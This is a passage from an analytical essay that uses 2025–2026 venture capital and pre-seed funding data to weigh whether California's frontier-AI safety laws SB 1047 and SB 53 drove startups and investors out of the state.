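According to the committee, two groups opposed SB 53 outright in September 2025: the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, which had said a year earlier that SB 1047 would force developers to flee. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had publicised the Encina study against SB 1047, now took the softer position of opposing SB 53 unless it was amended, as did the trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The committee cautioned that some groups' positions might not reflect the latest amendments.

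Anthropic, which had cautiously supported SB 1047, supported SB 53. The committee's summary does not list Google, Meta or OpenAI, which all opposed SB 1047, as supporters or opponents of SB 53. They may have dropped their opposition or left it to their trade groups.

Wiener wrote that SB 53 would let California "demonstrate that safety does not stifle success". This prediction is about as hard to disprove as the warning that SB 1047 created an incentive to leave, because California could succeed for reasons unrelated to the law.

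NVCA's complaint had changed by mid-2026. Its president, Bobby Franklin, wrote in the policy pages of PitchBook-NVCA's second-quarter *Venture Monitor* (2026) that startups faced "a growing regulatory patchwork" of state AI laws. Moving out of California would do little to solve that problem, because a company that sells in many states faces the patchwork wherever it has its office.

### California's $366 billion

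By August 20, 2026, California companies had raised about $366 billion in venture capital that year. Foley's *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom* (2026), which takes the figure from PitchBook data in the Wall Street Journal, puts this at more than three times the combined total for companies in the other 49 states. The previous record was $191.2 billion for all of 2025, by NVCA's count.

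*Billionaire Tax Threat Hasn’t Stifled Venture Capital Investment* (2026), a Los Angeles Times story republished by GovTech, gives the same total and three-to-one ratio, but also puts California's share of US venture capital at "around 90%". These figures are inconsistent, because a three-to-one ratio means a 75% share.

The 90% probably comes from dividing California's August figure by the national figure for June. PitchBook-NVCA put the national total at $412.7 billion on June 30, and $366 billion is 89% of that. The story also reports that 86 cents of every venture dollar went to AI companies, which matches PitchBook-NVCA's figure for the first half of the year. But the national total had risen to $515.8 billion by the end of September, according to NVCA (2026). If it grew steadily over the summer, it was about $470 billion on August 20, and California's share was about 78%, or three and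 a half times the rest of the country's.

That share is still unusually high, up from the roughly 60% that NVCA counted for 2025, or the 62% that Axios reported. OpenAI and Anthropic account for much of the rise. The Los Angeles Times attributed half of California's total to the two companies, but their announced rounds add up to more. GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* (2026) reported that OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic raised $30 billion in the first quarter. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second, which brings the two companies to $217 billion, or 59% of the state's total. Timing may explain part of the gap between the two shares, since investors had committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion earlier.

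| Companies counted, January 1 to August 20, 2026 | California | Other states (estimate) | California's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $366 billion | $104 billion | 78% |
| Without OpenAI and Anthropic, if they raised half of California's total | $183 billion | $104 billion | 64% |
| Without OpenAI and Anthropic, if they raised $217 billion | $149 billion | $104 billion | 59% |

If the ratio were exactly three to one, each share would be three or four points lower. By NVCA's figures, California's share in 2025 was about 54%, excluding OpenAI's $40 billion round but including Anthropic. So California's share seems to have risen in 2026 even for other companies, though by much less than it did overall.

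OpenAI and Anthropic are almost certainly large frontier developers with the full set of duties under SB 53, and investors gave them more money than any startups had ever raised. A maximum fine of $1 million per violation was never likely to worry someone buying into a $65 billion round. Still, the funding is evidence against the claim that investors would avoid companies covered by a Californian safety law.

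### The number of deals

American startups raised $51.4 billion in deals under $100 million in the first half of 2026, almost exactly the pace of 2025, according to PitchBook-NVCA. The median seed round shrank from $3.5 million to $3 million, while the median for every later stage grew.

The Bay Area had 761 deals in the second quarter, up from 633 in the second quarter of 2024, when SB 1047 was passing the Senate. Deals also rose elsewhere, and the region's share of all US deals was about 21% in both quarters. The comparison uses the same quarter of each year because deal counts regularly spike in the first quarter. Aaron Hagar of SSTI, a group that studies regional innovation policy, traced those spikes to accelerators, the programmes that fund startups in batches.

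The Bay Area had 22% of US deals in the first three quarters of 2025, by Stanford's count. If SB 53 pushed 5% of the region's deals into other states, that share would fall to about 21%. A fall that small is well within the normal variation from quarter to quarter, so the share alone couldn't show whether the law had caused it.

Los Angeles, which has the same state laws, had 6.3% of US deals in 2025 and 6.2% in the second quarter of 2026. If SB 53 were driving startups out of California, Los Angeles's share should also have fallen noticeably.

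The Bay Area's true share may also be slightly higher than reported. PitchBook-NVCA counted 211 deals in the Philadelphia area, more than in Boston. Its definition of that area includes part of Delaware, so some of those deals may belong to startups that are registered in Delaware but operate elsewhere.

PitchBook-NVCA estimates that 5,674 US companies raised venture money for the first time in the first half of 2026, which put the year on course for a record. It attributes this to AI coding tools and to models that founders can build on without training their own. The estimate isn't broken down by state, so it can't show whether founders were choosing to start companies outside California.

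### Pre-seed funding and Austin

Pre-seed funding, the small sums founders raise before a seed round, goes to the youngest startups. Carta's *Six ways the map of U.S. pre-seed funding shifted* (2026) compares the second quarter of 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, with the second quarter of 2026, when the law was in force.

| Pre-seed funding on Carta | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1.2 billion (42.9% of US) | $1.5 billion (52%) |
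| Bay Area | About $770 million | $1.26 billion |
| Rest of California | About $430 million | About $240 million |
| New York State | $417 million (14.8%) | $242.9 million (8.6%) |
| Austin | $43.3 million | $227 million |

The 2025 Bay Area figure is calculated from the 64% growth Carta reports, and the figures for the rest of California are the state totals minus the Bay Area figures.

Austin is the strongest evidence for the view that AI startups are leaving California for Texas. Its pre-seed funding grew more than fivefold in a year, and it rose from sixth to third among American metropolitan areas. Texas overtook New York to become the second-largest state for pre-seed funding.

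In Carta's data, California's share of venture investment rose by nine percentage points, while the combined share of five Northeastern states fell from 27.4% to 18%. Carta's totals don't show where founders came from, so some may still have left San Francisco for Austin, but not enough to stop California's share from growing.

A few large rounds probably explain much of Austin's jump. The average pre-seed round on Carta was about $276,000, and at that size Austin would have needed more than 650 additional rounds in one quarter to produce the increase. PitchBook-NVCA, which uses different data, counted only 100 Austin deals of all kinds in that quarter. That was 2.7% of the national total, about the same share as in the autumn of 2024.

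The fall in pre-seed funding in the rest of California is more surprising than Austin's rise. Funding outside the Bay Area seems to have dropped by almost half, even though San Diego's grew from $11.7 million to $60.1 million. The size of the drop is uncertain because the state's totals are rounded. SB 53 can't explain why pre-seed funding grew in the Bay Area but fell in the rest of the state.

Carta also found that investors were making fewer pre-seed investments but investing about the same total amount. The average round grew by 27%, which implies roughly a fifth fewer rounds. That makes it harder for founders to raise their first funding, but the decline was nationwide.

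### The third quarter and the new funds

American startups raised $98.4 billion in the third quarter, by NVCA's count. Bishop (2026) reported in *Rocket fuel* that this was 40% less than in the previous quarter, but the published PitchBook-NVCA totals imply a fall of about a third. Without Anthropic's $65 billion, the second quarter's total would have been about $80 billion, less than the third quarter's. The estimated number of deals in the third quarter, 5,012, was slightly above the average for the first two quarters.

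Seattle startups raised a record $3.5 billion while venture investment slowed nationally. Bishop attributes the record to large rounds for Stoke Space, which builds rockets, Helion, which is working on nuclear fusion, and Temporal, which makes software for developers. None of them is a frontier AI lab that left California to avoid regulation.

New York passed the Bay Area in the number of funds closed by newer venture firms for the first time in 20 years, Robbins (2026) reported in December in *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge*. This could matter to small startups later, because a new firm with a small fund is often their first investor. The numbers are low, though, and NVCA counted only 81 first-time funds nationwide through September, on course for the fewest in a decade. The headline attributes the shift to AI's dominance of San Francisco, and New York would be an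 odd choice for firms avoiding AI regulation, because its own frontier AI law takes effect in January 2027.

### How good a test 2026 was

These figures can't isolate the effect of SB 53, because the AI boom centred on San Francisco would have put California and the other states on different trends even without the law. On Carta, California's pre-seed funding grew by about 25% between the two quarters, while the other states' fell by about 16%. Applying the difference-in-differences method that Jia and colleagues used to study GDPR would attribute an increase of roughly 40 percentage points to SB 53, which is implausible for a reporting law. The boom could just as easily hide a loss of several percent from the law.

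The most likely causes of the boom have little to do with regulation. PitchBook-NVCA attributes it to the scarcity of people who can build leading AI systems. They are concentrated on the West Coast, and investors put their money where those people are. The law firm Foley's advice to founders covers hiring, intellectual property and how to explain an AI product to investors, but does not mention SB 53, although the firm had written a whole article about complying with SB 1047.

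The 2026 figures are a fairly good test of the claim that any Californian law on frontier models would scare off founders and investors it didn't cover. Midha and a16z thought fear would spread far beyond the companies with legal duties, and Nous Research's planned move suggested that it might. SB 53 uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as SB 1047, comes from the same senator and deals with the same catastrophes. If the existence of such a law were enough to scare uncovered startups, the effect would likely have shown in Bay Area pre-seed funding, which instead grew by 64%.

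Venture investment in 2026 was a poor test of SB 1047's more demanding provisions, because investors did not have to account for yearly audits, an open-ended duty of care or penalties of 10% of a training run's computing cost. A founder willing to publish a transparency report might still have left California to avoid those provisions.

Investors have also had little chance to see how strictly California will enforce even SB 53, the lighter law. As of early December 2026, the attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under it. Developers' incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services has until January 1, 2027 to send the legislature its first anonymised summary of them. After GDPR, investment fell mainly once enforcement began. SB 53's duties have applied since January 2026, but the first fine could still deter some investors.

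Investors may also have expected SB 53 not to last. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would set federal rules and temporarily override state AI laws, though PitchBook-NVCA reported that it met immediate resistance. An investor who gave such a bill an even chance of passing would have halved the expected cost of SB 53. That is a real saving for a large developer, though the cost was small to begin with. Startups with no duties under the law had almost no costs to reduce, so hopes for a federal override can't explain much of the calm among small companies.

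SB 53 also gives companies less reason to move than a law that only California had. New York has passed a law with the same scope, and Illinois has passed one similar to New York's. Both take effect in January 2027. A large developer that moved from San Francisco to Manhattan would therefore keep most of its duties. Texas and Washington remain possible destinations, but a developer there that sells to customers in California and New York might still have to comply with those states' laws. In 2024, critics of SB 1047 imagined California acting alone. It would have done so for at least a while if the bill had become law, and companies would have had somewhat more to gain from leaving than they did in 2026.
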